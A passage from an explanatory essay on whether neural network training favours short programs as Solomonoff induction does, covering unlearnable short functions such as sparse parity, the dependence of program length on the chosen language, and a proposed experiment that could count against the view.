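Proponents admit the theory is incomplete. Programs are discrete, while weights vary continuously, so nobody has defined exactly where one program ends and another begins. Nobody knows how gradient descent could find short programs efficiently either, when the known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time.

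One proposed answer is based on the fact that many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. For instance, if a neuron never activates, the weights that carry its output can take any value. A solution that leaves many weights free takes up more of the space that training searches, so training may be more likely to reach it. This would favour networks that behave like smaller ones, and it might also explain how "short" can apply to networks with the same number of parameters.

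### Short programs that training does not find

Some short programs are very hard for gradient descent to learn. Suppose the input has 100 bits, and the right answer depends on whether an odd number of ten particular bits are 1. Specifying those ten positions takes fewer than 70 bits, so the program is short. But training appears to need roughly n^k steps when k of the n input bits matter, which here is 10^20 steps. Some functions from cryptography are even harder. They have short programs, but no efficient method can learn them from examples.

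Solomonoff induction would need little data for any of these, so training does not find the shortest program for every kind of data. Proponents can reply that training favours short programs among those it can reach, and that most real problems have short programs it can reach. This is plausible, but the explanation then depends on which programs gradient descent can reach, which cannot be predicted from program length alone.

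Programs that compress the same data can also disagree about what comes next, as in the 01010101 example. Solomonoff induction keeps every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. A network may learn only one of them, and the training loss does not show which. Gibson and colleagues saw this at their threshold, where networks trained on the same chains developed different circuits.

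### Short in which language?

Program length also depends on the programming language. If a language had a built-in command for "print 01 four times, then 1 forever", the second program in the example could take 5 bits and the first 11. The mixture would then favour 1 as the next symbol by 64 to 1 on the same data.

The standard defence is that translating between two languages adds at most a constant number of bits, the length of a translator. This constant stops mattering on an endless sequence, but in a short prompt it can outweigh everything else. If translation changes lengths by up to c bits, Li and Teng's bound on an approximate predictor's average error in the new language includes a term proportional to 4^c × η, where η is the original excess loss. For c = 10, the factor 4^c is about a million.

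Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, changing how often each random program comes up is equivalent to changing the machine that runs the programs. They use this result to justify sampling useful programs more often. It also means that a predictor that favours long programs in one language may favour short ones in another. Someone who can choose the language after seeing the results can therefore describe a very wide range of preferences as a preference for short programs.

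A neural network's architecture partly serves as the programming language, as it does when three numbers describe an induction circuit. *Solomonoff induction* disputes that Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, or an ideal for machine learning. One reason is that the theory does not specify which language suits the real world.

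### What would count against the view

A fair test would fix in advance the language used to write the rules and the measure of their length. Researchers could then train networks on data in which many prompts fit both a short rule and a longer one that predicts a different next symbol. The longer rule would be more common, so the best predictor would favour it. If the networks still favoured the shorter rule, especially early in training, that preference could not come from the data. If they followed the frequencies from the start, regardless of rule length, that would be evidence against the view that networks favour short programs.

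The experiment would also have to control for how quickly a network learns each rule in isolation. Otherwise it might only show that networks favour the rules they learn fastest, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* already counts as a kind of simplicity. Among rules that are equally common and equally quick to learn, Solomonoff induction predicts that each extra bit of length halves a rule's weight. If length made no difference among such rules, networks would have no separate preference for short programs, at least in the chosen language.
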